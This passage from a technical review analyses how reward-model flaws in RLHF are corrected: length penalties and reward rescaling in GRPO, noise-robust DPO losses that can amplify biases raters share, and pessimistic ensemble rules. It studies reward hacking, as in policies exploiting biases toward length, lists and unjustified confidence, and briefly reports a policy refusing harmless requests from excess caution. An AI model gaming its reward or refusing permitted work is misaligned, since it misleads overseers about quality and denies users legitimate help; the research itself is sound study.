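Offsetting errors could also explain the result if the reward for length had favored hedged answers and so counteracted the reward for confidence. The Skywork reward model does have other flaws. Lamparth and colleagues cite an audit by Wang and colleagues in which it favored 10 of 17 tested features that an AI judge disliked, including invented supporting details and a made-up quotation from a named official. But the audit did not test stated confidence.

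It is harder to tell whether a change in optimization strength caused the loss. GRPO usually divides each group's scores by their standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 3 points for the reward model's scores and 4 for an uncorrelated length penalty, it is 5 for the total. After the division, the reward model's scores have 60% of their former weight. But weaker optimization of those scores should leave the policy closer to the untrained model, which answered 56% of the trivia questions correctly. Optimization strength could explain the loss only if the penalty moved the policy further from its starting point overall.

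Lamparth and colleagues suggest checking whether the reward model gives confident answers higher scores when length stays the same. This would show whether the second flaw exists, but not whether it lowered accuracy. To test that, they would have to train policies with and without the length penalty on a reward model that no longer favors confidence. If the penalty did not lower accuracy in those runs, the two flaws had been offsetting each other. Such runs are feasible because Leng and colleagues proposed a way to calibrate reward models against overconfidence in 2025.

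If accuracy still fell, the next step would be to fit the penalty to the reward model's actual preference for length. If accuracy then recovered, that would show that the original penalty was too large, while a continued loss would suggest that the reward for length carried real information. All of these comparisons would need policies at the same KL divergence. A further run could test whether rewarding confidence directly, with no length penalty, is enough to make the policy less accurate.

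### Rescaling the reward instead of subtracting a penalty

Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, blame the form of the penalty. A subtracted penalty gives the policy a way to earn reward that has nothing to do with the quality of its answers. Their method, Group Relative Reward Rescaling, divides the reward by a factor that grows with length:

$$\hat r_i = \frac{r_i}{1 + \alpha\,\ell_i/\bar\ell}$$

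Here $r_i$ is the original reward of answer $i$, $\ell_i$ is its length, $\bar\ell$ is the average length in its group, and α sets the strength of the correction.

Suppose a right answer to a math problem earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0 before the length correction. With α at 0.33, a right answer of average length earns 0.75, one half as long earns 0.86, and one twice as long earns 0.60. A wrong answer earns 0 at any length. If the penalty is subtracted instead, a short wrong answer scores better than a long one, so the policy can gain by giving up early on problems it can't solve.

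GRPO makes this worse. If every answer in a group is wrong, their rewards differ only by the length penalty. Dividing by the standard deviation then scales those differences up to the usual size, however small the penalty was. In tests by Li and colleagues, subtracting a length penalty shortened answers quickly and lowered the task reward at every strength they tried, while rescaling did not.

Rescaling has a similar problem when every answer in a group is right, because the longer ones fall below the group's average reward. Li and colleagues leave such groups out of training. They choose α in a short trial at the start, taking the largest value at which a top-scoring answer of average length almost always stays above the group's average.

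For chat, they used the same Skywork reward model as Lamparth and colleagues. They first converted each score into a number between 0 and 1, based on how far it was above or below a reference answer's score. Rescaling needs a step like this because dividing a negative reward by a larger number raises it, which would reward bad answers for being long.

The conversion also affects when length matters. Li and colleagues set α for chat at only 0.00133. When an answer scores the same as the reference answer, its reward is 0.5. Raising its score by one point adds 0.23 to the reward, while doubling its length from the average subtracts less than 0.001. When an answer is already seven points ahead, its reward is 0.9991, and no further gain in score could offset doubling its length. This fits the training curves, in which answers first grew longer and then became shorter again.

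| Policy | Training | Arena-Hard-Auto | Tokens | AlpacaEval | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 66.6 | 1,139 | 40.1 | 737 |
| Qwen3-4B | GRPO | 85.8 | 2,374 | 33.9 | 1,993 |
| Qwen3-4B | GRPO with rescaling | 85.9 | 1,377 | 44.1 | 859 |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 77.2 | 1,171 | 50.2 | 778 |
| Qwen3-8B | GRPO | 90.6 | 2,343 | 53.5 | 1,670 |
| Qwen3-8B | GRPO with rescaling | 92.8 | 1,178 | 55.8 | 765 |

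Both benchmarks use an AI judge, and the AlpacaEval scores adjust for length. On Arena-Hard-Auto, the larger policy improved from 77.2 to 92.8 with almost no change in answer length. Most of that gain came from GRPO itself, which reached 90.6 without rescaling. Rescaling added 2.2 points for the larger policy and almost nothing for the smaller one, but it halved or nearly halved the length of the answers compared with plain GRPO. It made the most difference to the smaller policy on AlpacaEval, where plain GRPO lowered the score by 6.2 points and GRPO with rescaling raised it by 4.0.

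A reward model with the same flaws therefore produced a good result with one length correction and a bad one with another. Rescaling may not be the whole reason. Li and colleagues trained larger policies, let them write up to 4,096 tokens, and limited how much reward a high score could earn. Without correction, the answers doubled in length, so there was length inflation to prevent, and the correction brought them back to about their original length. In Lamparth and colleagues' experiment, uncorrected training lengthened the answers by only 12 tokens, and the harmful penalty removed 34. The milder penalty returned the answers to about their original length and did no clear harm.

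The chat results also don't show whether rescaling avoids the loss of factual accuracy, because Li and colleagues measured judges' preferences and length, but not accuracy or stated confidence. Using rescaling in the trivia experiment would show whether it does. If accuracy recovered while the reward model still favored confidence, the subtracted penalty would be the more likely cause of the original drop in accuracy.

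### Harm without a reward model

Li and colleagues also trained policies on math problems, where a program checks the final answer instead of a learned reward model. Any harm from a length correction here therefore can't come from exposing a reward model's bias toward confidence. They compared their method with four policies that other researchers had trained to reason more briefly and published. All five started from the same 7-billion-parameter model, which solved 52.4% of the problems from the 2024 AIME, a hard mathematics competition. The four published policies scored between 47.9% and 51.7%. Plain GRPO reached 57.1%, and GRPO with rescaling reached 60.1% with 28% fewer tokens. Some of the four did better than the starting model on easier problems, so they may have cut reasoning that only the hard problems needed.

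In a test on a smaller model, one penalty lowered accuracy on the easier problems instead. It applied only to correct answers and measured each answer's length in standard deviations from the group's average. When the policy is confident, its answers all have similar lengths, so a few extra tokens count as a large deviation. Accuracy on MATH500, which contains competition problems easier than the AIME's, was 60.5%, compared with 87.2% under plain GRPO, while AIME accuracy barely changed. When asked to rotate the complex number 7 + 2i counterclockwise by 90 degrees, the policy wrote a single incorrect line of algebra and answered −2i instead of −2 + 7i.

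Rescaling also lowered the 7-billion-parameter policy's scores on two programming benchmarks, by 0.8 and 0.2 points compared with plain GRPO, though the policy used about a third fewer tokens on one and less than half as many on the other. With α at 1, the answers became much shorter and the policy improved less over its starting point.

### The same correction in different settings

Bu and colleagues (2025) compared three corrections on one policy, which makes the effect of overcorrecting easier to see. Length balancing is the method from *A Long Way to Go*. ODIN splits the reward model into a part that tracks length and a part that tracks quality, and discards the first. Adaptive mitigation, Bu and colleagues' own method, keeps the length part but weights it according to the prompt. Lamparth and colleagues report how often GPT-4o preferred each resulting policy to the uncorrected one.

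| Correction | Average tokens | Wins | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 261 | – | – |
| Adaptive mitigation | 228 | 37% | 28% |
| ODIN | 206 | 28% | 31% |
| Length balancing | 125 | 25% | 45% |

The policy averaged 198 tokens before reward training. Policies trained with a length correction did worse as their answers got shorter, and the only one that clearly lost wrote much shorter answers than the original policy. On prompts where raters wanted a longer answer, ODIN and length balancing more than doubled the reward model's failure rate. Lost information therefore seems a more likely cause of the worse answers than a second flaw. However, the three methods differ in more than how strongly they correct for length, and nobody measured whether confidence or other features changed.

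Adaptive mitigation did less well in another setting. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) studied process reward models, which score each step of a solution instead of the whole answer, in *CoLD*. They drew 16 solutions to each math problem from a fixed policy and kept the one whose weakest step scored highest. Their correction combines a length penalty with a second model trained to estimate the part of the score due to length. Another correction, from *Loose Lips Sink Ships*, trains a small extra model alongside the reward model to absorb the length bias, then discards the extra model. The table lists average accuracy on two benchmarks, with the average length of the chosen solutions in parentheses.

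| Correction | Llama-3-70B | MetaMath-Mistral-7B | MuggleMath-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.9 (440) | 48.2 (445) | 44.8 (350) |
| Length penalty | 58.2 (398) | 48.4 (381) | 44.7 (328) |
| *Loose Lips Sink Ships* | 59.2 (369) | 46.3 (391) | 43.9 (320) |
| Adaptive mitigation | 57.6 (480) | 43.8 (498) | 40.9 (418) |
| *CoLD* | 61.5 (258) | 49.3 (308) | 45.9 (276) |

The *Loose Lips* method raised accuracy by 1.3 points with one policy and lowered it by 1.9 with another. We would expect this from the impossibility proof in the previous section, since the value of a correction can depend on the policy that supplies the responses. Adaptive mitigation lowered accuracy with all three policies and made the chosen solutions longer, so it failed at its main task here. The plain penalty changed accuracy by at most 0.3 points, probably because Zheng and colleagues used a mild one that shortened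 solutions by only 6% to 14%.

Other corrections have done well on every policy measure their developers reported. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* fits a curve to the relation between length and score. Its method raised the length-controlled win rate in all seven settings tested and shortened the answers each time. A method by Liu and colleagues (2025) mixes responses to different prompts into the preference data, so the reward model can't rely on features unrelated to the prompt. It raised the length-controlled win rate from 33% to 52%, but the reward model's accuracy on reasoning questions fell from 94.6% to 90.6%.

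### Problems that remain after a length penalty

If a policy trained with a length penalty still exploits the reward model, the penalty has not necessarily made anything worse. In *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained several policies with the subtracted penalty from *A Long Way to Go*. According to Lamparth and colleagues, the win rate still declined late in training, and the policies had begun to refuse harmless requests out of excessive caution. They count this as another case of pressure moving to an uncorrected feature. But Miao and colleagues showed the refusals only through examples and did not compare their frequency with that of a policy trained without the penalty, which may have refused just as often.

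Their other results suggest that the length penalty helped. They compared several training methods with their own, which penalizes changes in the size of the signals passing through the policy's last layer. On prompts that test for harmful answers, GPT-4 preferred their method to plain reinforcement learning in 78% of cases, but to reinforcement learning with a length penalty in only 52%. The length-penalized policy was a stronger opponent than the plain one in all eight comparisons on Llama-3-8B and Llama-2-7B. This evidence is indirect because a judge's preferences may not be consistent across opponents.

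One way to stop pressure from moving between features is to control many of them at once. In *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2025) used a language model to infer why raters had preferred each response in a dataset. The model chose from 25 reasons, grouped under style, tone, harmlessness, background knowledge and informativeness. In each later round of training, Kim and colleagues assigned reasons to the new prompts in the same proportions as in the original data, and told the policy in its instructions which qualities to aim for.

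Their method raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval by 7.66%, 2.11% more than ordinary repeated DPO. It also reduced length bias, although it doesn't target length. The approach resembles the economists' advice to reduce all distortions together, and it has the same weakness. It can hold steady only the features on its list, so a feature such as unjustified confidence could still grow if none of the 25 reasons describes it.

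## Noise-robust losses when some errors are systematic

Random mistakes in preference labels shrink a reward model's scores, so a noise-robust loss that undoes the shrinkage can also strengthen any bias the raters share.

### Two losses with opposite effects

Suppose raters prefer response A to response B with probability $p$, and each recorded label then flips with probability ε, whatever the responses contain. The share of labels that favor A becomes

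$$q = (1-\varepsilon)p + \varepsilon(1-p) = (1-2\varepsilon)p + \varepsilon.$$

With $p = 0.8$ and $\varepsilon = 0.2$, this is 0.68. A reward model that fits the labels exactly gives A a margin (score gap) of $\ln(0.68/0.32)$, or 0.75, instead of 1.39. A flip rate of 20% is not extreme, since *ROPO* (2024) cites studies that put the noise in preference data at 20% to 40%.

Let $\mathcal{L}(w \succ l)$ be the ordinary loss on a pair whose label favors response $w$ over response $l$. Two corrections are in common use:

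$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{conservative}} = (1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal{L}(w \succ l) + \varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}(l \succ w)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{robust}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal{L}(w \succ l) - \varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}(l \succ w)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

Eric Mitchell proposed the conservative loss for DPO in 2023. In *Provably Robust DPO*, Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) designed the robust loss so that its average over random label flips equals the ordinary loss on the unflipped labels. Either loss can also be used to train a separate reward model. The two are easy to confuse, and *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) prints the conservative formula under the robust loss's name.

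With plenty of data, the two losses move the margin in opposite directions:

| Loss | Labels flipped | Fitted preference for A | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 0.80 | 1.39 |
| Ordinary | 20% | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| Conservative | 20% | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| Robust | 20% | 0.80 | 1.39 |

The conservative loss in effect flips the labels a second time, so it shrinks the margin further. Only the robust loss restores it.

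The losses also differ when a flexible model sees each pair only once and can memorize its label. In Chowdhury and colleagues' calculations, the ordinary loss pushes the margin toward the recorded label less and less as the margin grows. At ε = 0.2, the conservative loss stops pushing at a margin of 1.39, while the push from the robust loss never falls below a third of the ordinary loss's maximum. With the robust loss, a wrong label can therefore produce a huge margin unless similar pairs are labeled correctly or training ends early. The robust loss also needs about $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as much data as the ordinary loss with clean labels, which is 2.8 times as much at ε = 0.2 and 25 times at ε = 0.4.

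### When undoing the noise exposes a bias

The robust loss doesn't distinguish a margin that reflects quality from one that reflects a shared preference for long answers. In the example, it stretches both by a factor of about 1.84. The following calculation is original to this report. It uses the earlier formula, in which the loss from reward errors is the variance of the proxy's error divided by 2β.

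Suppose the true reward has a standard deviation of 1 across the reference policy's responses, and the raters' shared bias has a standard deviation of $b$ and is uncorrelated with the true reward. Treat the shrinkage from random flips as a uniform factor $k = 0.75/1.39 = 0.54$. Before the correction, the proxy is missing a fraction $1-k$ of the true reward and contains a fraction $k$ of the bias. Afterwards it contains all of both. The losses are

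$$\text{before: } \frac{(1-k)^2 + k^2b^2}{2\beta}, \qquad\qquad \text{after: } \frac{b^2}{2\beta}.$$

The correction is harmful when $b > \sqrt{(1-k)/(1+k)}$, which here is about 0.54, coincidentally the same as $k$. At β = 1, the correction lowers the loss from 0.12 to 0.05 when the bias is 0.3, but raises it from 0.25 to 0.50 when the bias is as large as the true signal. With a flip rate of 10%, $k$ is 0.75 and the threshold falls to 0.37, so when there is less noise, a smaller bias is enough to make the correction harmful.

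This is a second-best interaction, because the shrinkage had been limiting the bias's effect. But it arises only from the scale of the reward. If the developer raises β by the same factor of 1.84, the corrected reward trains the same policy as the uncorrected one. When the bias is as large as the signal, the best β is 2 with the correction and 1.09 without it, and the loss is 0.25 either way. Training systems that divide the scores by their standard deviation make this adjustment automatically.

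The correction looks better when measured by true reward alone. With $b = 1$ and β fixed at 1, it raises true reward from 0.54 to 1, because the stretched reward moves the policy further. The KL divergence also rises, from 0.30 to 1. The correction would lower true reward only if the biased feature were itself harmful at its new level. For example, if true reward drops by half the squared distance from the ideal length, the correction lowers it once $b$ exceeds about 1.14.

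### Noise does more than shrink the scores

Real flips shrink some margins more than others. At ε = 0.2, a small length bias keeps 60% of its effect on the fitted margin when two responses are otherwise equally good, but only 16% when raters would choose one of them 95% of the time. Even so, Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) note in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* that plain DPO learns the right relative weights in a linear model if the features are symmetrically distributed and the flips are independent of them.

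In neural reward models, label noise doesn't appear to shrink everything the model has learned equally. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, fitted two kinds of reward model, with 86 million and 2 billion parameters, to about 161,000 comparisons after randomly swapping some of the labels. The correlation between score and length was 0.16 with no swaps, 0.22 with 10% or 20%, and 0.29 with 30%. Uniform shrinkage would have left the correlation unchanged, so the noise seems to have weakened what the models learned about quality more than what they learned about length.

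If so, a loss that fully restored the clean fit would reduce length bias, and the calculation above would make that loss look worse than it is. But Wu used only the ordinary loss. The robust loss recovers the clean fit on average over many samples, but it can't replace information that a limited dataset has lost.

Wu also found that the effect of wrong labels depends heavily on which ones are wrong. Swapping the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins nearly destroyed the reward signal, while swapping the 30% with the largest margins left it largely intact, so a single flip rate can't describe both cases.

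### Tests with random flips

The first experiments favored the robust loss. Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large, an older language model, to continue movie reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier supplied both the labels and the true reward, so the labels had no systematic error. With 40% of the labels flipped, mean reward after 1,000 steps was 0.88 for DPO and 0.83 for the conservative loss. The robust loss reached 0.99, the same as DPO on clean labels. When they fitted a separate reward model instead, the conservative loss raised mean reward from 0.78 with the ordinary loss to 0.87, and the robust loss raised it to 0.94.

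They also trained on human comparisons without adding flips. With a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, the robust loss improved the starting model's win rate by 51%, DPO by 46% and the conservative loss by 39%. They picked the assumed flip rate of 10% because it worked best for the robust loss, then used it for the conservative loss too.

Luo and colleagues repeated the comparison with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and about 20,000 preference pairs from UltraFeedback, a public dataset. Both corrections used the true flip rate. The table lists win rates against DPO trained on the original labels, judged by a public reward model and averaged over three runs. The last column shows their own method, which estimates a separate reliability for each pair and reduces the weight of labels that the policy strongly contradicts.

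| Labels flipped | DPO | Conservative | Robust | Reliability-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45.9 | 43.9 | 49.4 | 53.4 |
| 20% | 41.7 | 36.6 | 46.6 | 53.7 |
| 30% | 34.5 | 29.9 | 40.0 | 55.1 |

The first three methods rank in the order of the margins they produce, as one would expect if the differences were mainly about scale. All runs used β = 0.01, so the experiment can't show whether plain DPO with a smaller β would have done as well as the robust loss.

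In simulations, they fitted a linear reward to comparisons with 10% to 40% of labels flipped. To separate scale from direction, they measured both the relative error of the fitted weights and the angle between the fitted and true weights. The flips were random in one version and depended on a feature unrelated to the true preference in the other. The feature-dependent flips also biased the direction that DPO learned.

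| Flips | Loss | Relative error | Angle (radians) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Ordinary | 0.632 | 0.383 |
| Random | Robust | 0.406 | 0.383 |
| Feature-dependent | Ordinary | 0.666 | 0.591 |
| Feature-dependent | Robust | 0.556 | 0.592 |

The robust loss corrected the scale of the weights but didn't change their direction. This left little room for improvement with feature-dependent flips, because the weights pointed 0.59 radians off and rescaling alone can't bring the relative error much below 0.56, the sine of that angle. Reliability weighting did slightly better, with an angle of 0.566 radians.

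These results overstate how well the corrections work, because Luo and colleagues tuned every method on clean validation data, which developers rarely have. When no labels were flipped, the robust loss raised the error from 0.162 to 0.445 by correcting for noise that wasn't there.

### Tests with flips that depend on the content

In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) made label flips depend on each pair's length, on how predictable the text was to the model, and on the reward margin. A randomly initialized noise model gave every pair a flip probability, and they reversed the label wherever this exceeded 0.8. This concentrates the errors in certain kinds of pair, where nearly every label is wrong. It doesn't favor long answers as such, because the noise model ignores which response comes first.

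Pythia-1B, a small language model, was trained on UltraFeedback. Accuracy here is how often the trained policy's implied reward ranks clean test pairs correctly, and the win rate is measured against the model before preference training.

| Labels flipped | Accuracy, DPO | Accuracy, robust | Win rate, DPO | Win rate, conservative | Win rate, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.2 | 70.1 | 67.0 | 66.7 | 65.6 |
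| 10% | 61.8 | 65.9 | 60.1 | 67.8 | 56.7 |
| 20% | 58.6 | 61.7 | 56.4 | 66.1 | 54.9 |
| 30% | 55.4 | 56.9 | 64.7 | 66.6 | 57.9 |
| 40% | 51.9 | 47.7 | 64.4 | 67.1 | 57.8 |

At flip rates of 10% to 30%, the robust loss raised accuracy on the fixed test pairs but lowered the win rate. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have adopted a correction that made the policy's answers worse. The conservative loss, the weakest of the three under random flips, had the highest win rate at every flip rate from 10% up.

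One possible explanation is that the robust loss never stops pushing the policy toward the given labels. When errors cluster in one kind of pair, few correctly labeled pairs of that kind remain to counteract this. The scores also vary in ways that have little to do with the amount of noise. For example, DPO did better with 30% of labels flipped than with 20%. With 1,000 prompts per comparison, only the robust loss's deficits at 30% and 40% are clearly larger than sampling error.

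On a second dataset, HH_Golden, the robust loss had a win rate of 82.8% when 10% of labels were flipped, compared with 34.1% for DPO. The preferred and rejected responses in HH_Golden come from very different sources, which makes DPO unusually fragile. The two losses had closer results on UltraFeedback with larger models. The robust loss was 3 points worse than DPO with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model at a 20% flip rate, and within about 1.3 points of DPO in the other three comparisons.

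Xu and colleagues also proposed their own loss, which estimates each pair's flip probability from its features. It had the highest win rate of all the methods at every flip rate above zero, on both datasets and all three models. However, they generated the noise with the same kind of feature-based model that the method fits, although they gave the method only the length features.

### Biases that raters share

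None of these corrections addresses a preference that most raters share. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes a shared influence on raters that moves a preference from 50% to 53%. An ordinary reward model learns this as a margin of 0.12. A reward model trained with a robust loss that assumes 20% random flips would adjust the 53% to 55% and learn a margin of 0.20.

Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, measured how strongly DPO picks up a bias that annotators share. They added a signature to the end of each UltraFeedback response and simulated 60 annotators who, on average, favored names associated with women and with Black people by about one unit of log-odds. DPO increased how often a half-billion-parameter model used a woman's name from 50% to 96%.

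They also proved that no one can detect such a bias from the labels alone. If every annotator favors a certain kind of name by one unit, the votes look exactly as they would if answers with those names were one unit better. Someone therefore has to specify which attribute shouldn't count. Their method then adds a separate bias term for that attribute to absorb the shared preference and keep the policy from learning it. It removed 81% to 95% of the shift in the use of names. On real comparisons from 227 annotators, it removed about half of the extra length that DPO had added.

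The experiment did not include the conservative or robust loss, but we can use the flip formula to estimate the effect random noise would have had. Suppose the reference policy uses favored names half the time, β is 0.3, and the bias is one unit. The optimal policy then uses favored names 97% of the time. If 20% of the labels flip at random, the learned bias shrinks to 0.57 and the share falls to 87%. The robust loss would bring the share back to 97%.

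Estimating how reliable each annotator is doesn't solve the problem either. *RE-PO* (2025) models reliability as the probability that an annotator's label matches an underlying noise-free preference. An annotator who shares the majority's bias would look reliable by that standard. Methods that discount labels conflicting with the model's predictions could even strengthen a shared bias. If a reward model has learned to favor long answers, such methods could discount the label of a rater who correctly prefers a short one. This didn't happen in Luo and colleagues' simulations, but they warn that their guarantees require an initial fit that already points in the right direction.

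Correcting one declared bias can also let another grow. When Ferrara and colleagues applied Park and colleagues' length penalty for DPO at its published strength, answers shrank to 138 tokens, and the length-adjusted share with Markdown formatting rose to 70%, from 62% under plain DPO. At a quarter of that strength, the formatting rate was about the same as under plain DPO.

No published experiment appears to compare losses while varying both random flips and a shared bias. Luo and colleagues tested random and feature-dependent flips separately. Wu added random flips to data with a natural length bias, but used only one loss. Ferrara and colleagues planted a shared bias without adding flips. Adding random flips to their signed responses would be enough to test the calculation above, which predicts that the robust loss will increase the use of favored names at a fixed β, and that raising β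 will undo the increase.

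## Pessimism when all the reward models share a bias

When all the models in an ensemble share a bias, it doesn't make their scores differ, so pessimism leaves it at its full weight in the reward. If their scores differ on real quality, pessimism reduces the weight of quality, and the bias makes up a larger share of the reward.

### Why the highest score is usually too high

Suppose the scores of 100 equally good responses contain independent errors with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The highest score will be about 2.5 too high on average. Best-of-n selects for high scores, so it favors responses with large positive errors. Training a policy does the same with many more responses.

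Selection also favors the least reliable scores. If the errors have a standard deviation of 1 for 50 of the responses and 0.2 for the other 50, the winner will nearly always come from the first 50, though those responses are no better. A developer who knew which scores were unreliable could subtract more from them, but *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) points out that GRPO's standardization treats every score in a group as equally reliable.

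Uncertainty justifies pessimism only if the developer also wants protection against the worst plausible reward. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) shows that one common Bayesian treatment of the training objective raises the reward of uncertain responses.

### Combining an ensemble's scores

Suppose four members of an ensemble give a response a score of 2 and the fifth gives it −3. All five give another response 0.5. The table compares common ways to combine the scores.

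| Rule | Disputed response | Agreed response |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 | 0.5 |
| Mean minus one standard deviation | −1.2 | 0.5 |
| Mean minus half the variance | −1.5 | 0.5 |
| Minimum | −3 | 0.5 |

The mean ranks the disputed response above the agreed one, and the pessimistic rules reverse that order. If all five members wrongly gave a third response a score of 3, every rule would also give it a 3.

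Hahami and colleagues derive these rules, apart from the one with the standard deviation, from a single formula. For $K$ members with scores $r_i$, the pessimistic reward is

$$-\tau \log\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{-r_i/\tau}\right).$$

The formula gives the worst average score that an adversary could produce by shifting weight toward the low-scoring members, with a penalty of τ per unit of KL divergence. A very large τ gives the mean, and a τ close to zero gives the minimum. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the formula becomes the mean minus the variance divided by 2τ. For other distributions, this is only an approximation and can be very inaccurate. At τ = 0.25, the exact formula gives the disputed response −2.6, but the approximation gives −9, far below any member's score.

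All the pessimistic rules assume that the spread of the scores indicates their error. Small ensembles don't even measure the spread well. With five members and normally distributed scores, the estimated variance has a typical relative error of 71%.

### What disagreement can't reveal

Suppose every member of an ensemble gives an extra point to answers that contain lists. If answers with lists were one point better, unbiased members would produce the same scores. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) uses this argument to prove that no calculation on the scores alone can identify a shared error. To identify one, the developer needs outside evidence, such as results from a program that checks answers. Ferrara and colleagues' proof about preference labels has the same structure.

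Adding members to the ensemble doesn't help much either. If each member's error has variance 1 and any two errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging five members reduces the variance to 0.6, and adding more can't reduce it below 0.5. At a correlation of 0.9, averaging five members leaves an error variance of 0.92, while the average variance among their scores is 0.08. As the correlation rises, the members disagree less, even though averaging removes less of their error.

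### How pessimism can increase a bias's share

The following example is original to this report. A reward depends on three independent features, each with variance 1: a kind of quality that the ensemble's members agree on, a kind they disagree on, and a bias they share. The members' average coefficients on these features are (1, 1, 0.5), and the true coefficients are (1, 1, 0).

In the earlier Gaussian model, the policy's average features move in proportion to these coefficients, and the KL divergence depends only on the total distance moved. The bias's share of the movement is its own shift divided by that distance:

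$$\frac{0.5}{\sqrt{1^2 + 1^2 + 0.5^2}} = 0.33.$$

Now suppose the members' coefficients for the disputed quality have a standard deviation of 0.8. Subtracting one standard deviation of the scores cuts this coefficient from 1 to 0.2 for every response with more of that quality than average. If we treat the cut as uniform, the bias's share becomes

$$\frac{0.5}{\sqrt{1^2 + 0.2^2 + 0.5^2}} = 0.44.$$

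In the opposite case, the members score both kinds of quality alike but differ on the bias. Pessimism then cuts the bias's coefficient by the same amount, from 0.5 to 0.1. The table compares the cases at a KL divergence of 0.5, where the total distance is 1.

| Reward | Coefficients | Bias's share | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the ensemble | (1, 1, 0.5) | 0.33 | 1.33 |
| Pessimistic, quality disputed | (1, 0.2, 0.5) | 0.44 | 1.06 |
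| Pessimistic, bias disputed | (1, 1, 0.1) | 0.07 | 1.41 |

With β fixed at 1, pessimism about the disputed quality lowers the KL divergence from 1.13 to 0.65 but doesn't make the policy more biased, since the biased feature still shifts by 0.5. That shift grows to 0.66 if the developer then lowers β to 0.76 to restore the original KL divergence, or if score normalization has the same effect as lowering β.

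Most of the harm comes from lost information. Even without the shared bias, the same cut would lower true reward from 1.41 to 1.18 at equal KL divergence. The interaction is truly second-best only if the error the members disagree about offsets the one they share. Suppose all the members over-reward length by one point. They also over-reward confidence by one point on average, but disagree about how much. With the earlier correlation of −0.8 between the two features, cutting the confidence error to 0.2 raises the loss from 0.2 to 0.36.

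Whether pessimism helps therefore depends on what the ensemble members disagree about. Length and formatting are easy to detect, so reward models trained on the same comparisons probably learn similar preferences for them. Factual accuracy is harder to judge and may cause more disagreement. An accidental preference for a rare token is likely to be limited to one member, so pessimism should work well against it.

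### Evidence from real ensembles

The best-known experiments are by Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?* They pretrained T5 five times at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, changing only the random seed between runs of the same size. For each task, they trained five reward models from each pretrained model. This let them compare ensembles whose members came from different pretraining runs with ensembles whose members came from the same run.

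The 25 reward models of each size were almost equally accurate on held-out data. But on two of the three tasks, models from different pretraining runs chose different responses in best-of-16 more than half the time. Much of this disagreement must have been error, because combining the models helped. On summaries of Reddit posts, best-of-n with a single 3-billion-parameter reward model beat the starting policy 85.3% of the time, as judged by a larger reward model. Averaging five models from one pretraining run raised this to 87.3%, and averaging five from different runs raised it to 90%.

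Pessimistic rules added little. The plain mean was usually the best rule or close to it, and the minimum was generally worse. However, the pessimistic rules did slightly better with smaller reward models on the summaries.

Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for errors that the ensembles had missed. They trained policies on the average score of five reward models from different pretraining runs:

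- A chat assistant put about half of its answers in list form, compared with about 8% of the responses in the preference data.
- Summaries doubled in length, and so did the longest stretch of text they had in common with the original post.
- A policy that they rewarded for factual consistency wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, which left less to get wrong.

Policies trained on the individual reward models learned similar behaviors. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well for responses near the boundary between good and bad, but underestimate it for responses far from the training data, where all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

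Because the policies in these examples were trained on the mean, the examples show that averaging leaves shared biases in place, but not that pessimism increases a bias's share. A direct test would be to train one policy on the mean and another on the minimum, then compare how often each writes lists at the same KL divergence.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) explains why averaging helps and why some errors remain. It treats the ensemble's members as independent draws from the reward models that a training process could produce. As the number of members $n$ grows, the gap in true reward between a policy trained on their mean and one trained on the average of all such reward models shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. If that average equals the true reward, ensembling removes all the harm from reward errors in the limit. If the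 training process is biased, the policy converges to one trained on the biased average. In the three-feature example, averaging more members would leave the bias's share at 0.33.

The proof covers the mean but none of the pessimistic rules, and Monteiro Paes and colleagues ran no ensemble experiments. Their bound can also be very loose, because it contains a constant that can be as large as 5 billion for rewards between −1 and 1 and β = 0.1.

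More recent experiments also found that combining reward models helps but doesn't solve the problem. Afrin and Shihab used five reward models to choose among 32 answers to each school math problem. Choosing by the minimum score or with an uncertainty penalty gave a correct answer for 10.8% of problems in each case, compared with 10.0% for the plain mean and 7.5% for the best single reward model. With 120 test problems, the difference between the mean and the pessimistic rules is well within sampling error. The language model that wrote the answers was also very weak, and only 41% of problems had a correct answer among the 32.

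*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes training on math problems with several language models as evaluators. Their combined reward was smoother than a single evaluator's, but late in training it kept rising while accuracy fell, as it had with one evaluator.

### Penalties for leaving the data

Pessimism can instead penalize responses that are unlike the data, whether or not the reward models disagree about them. The KL penalty does this, but Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that it is too weak, and propose a version of DPO that adds a chi-squared penalty. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, apply the same penalty when choosing among sampled responses. It equals

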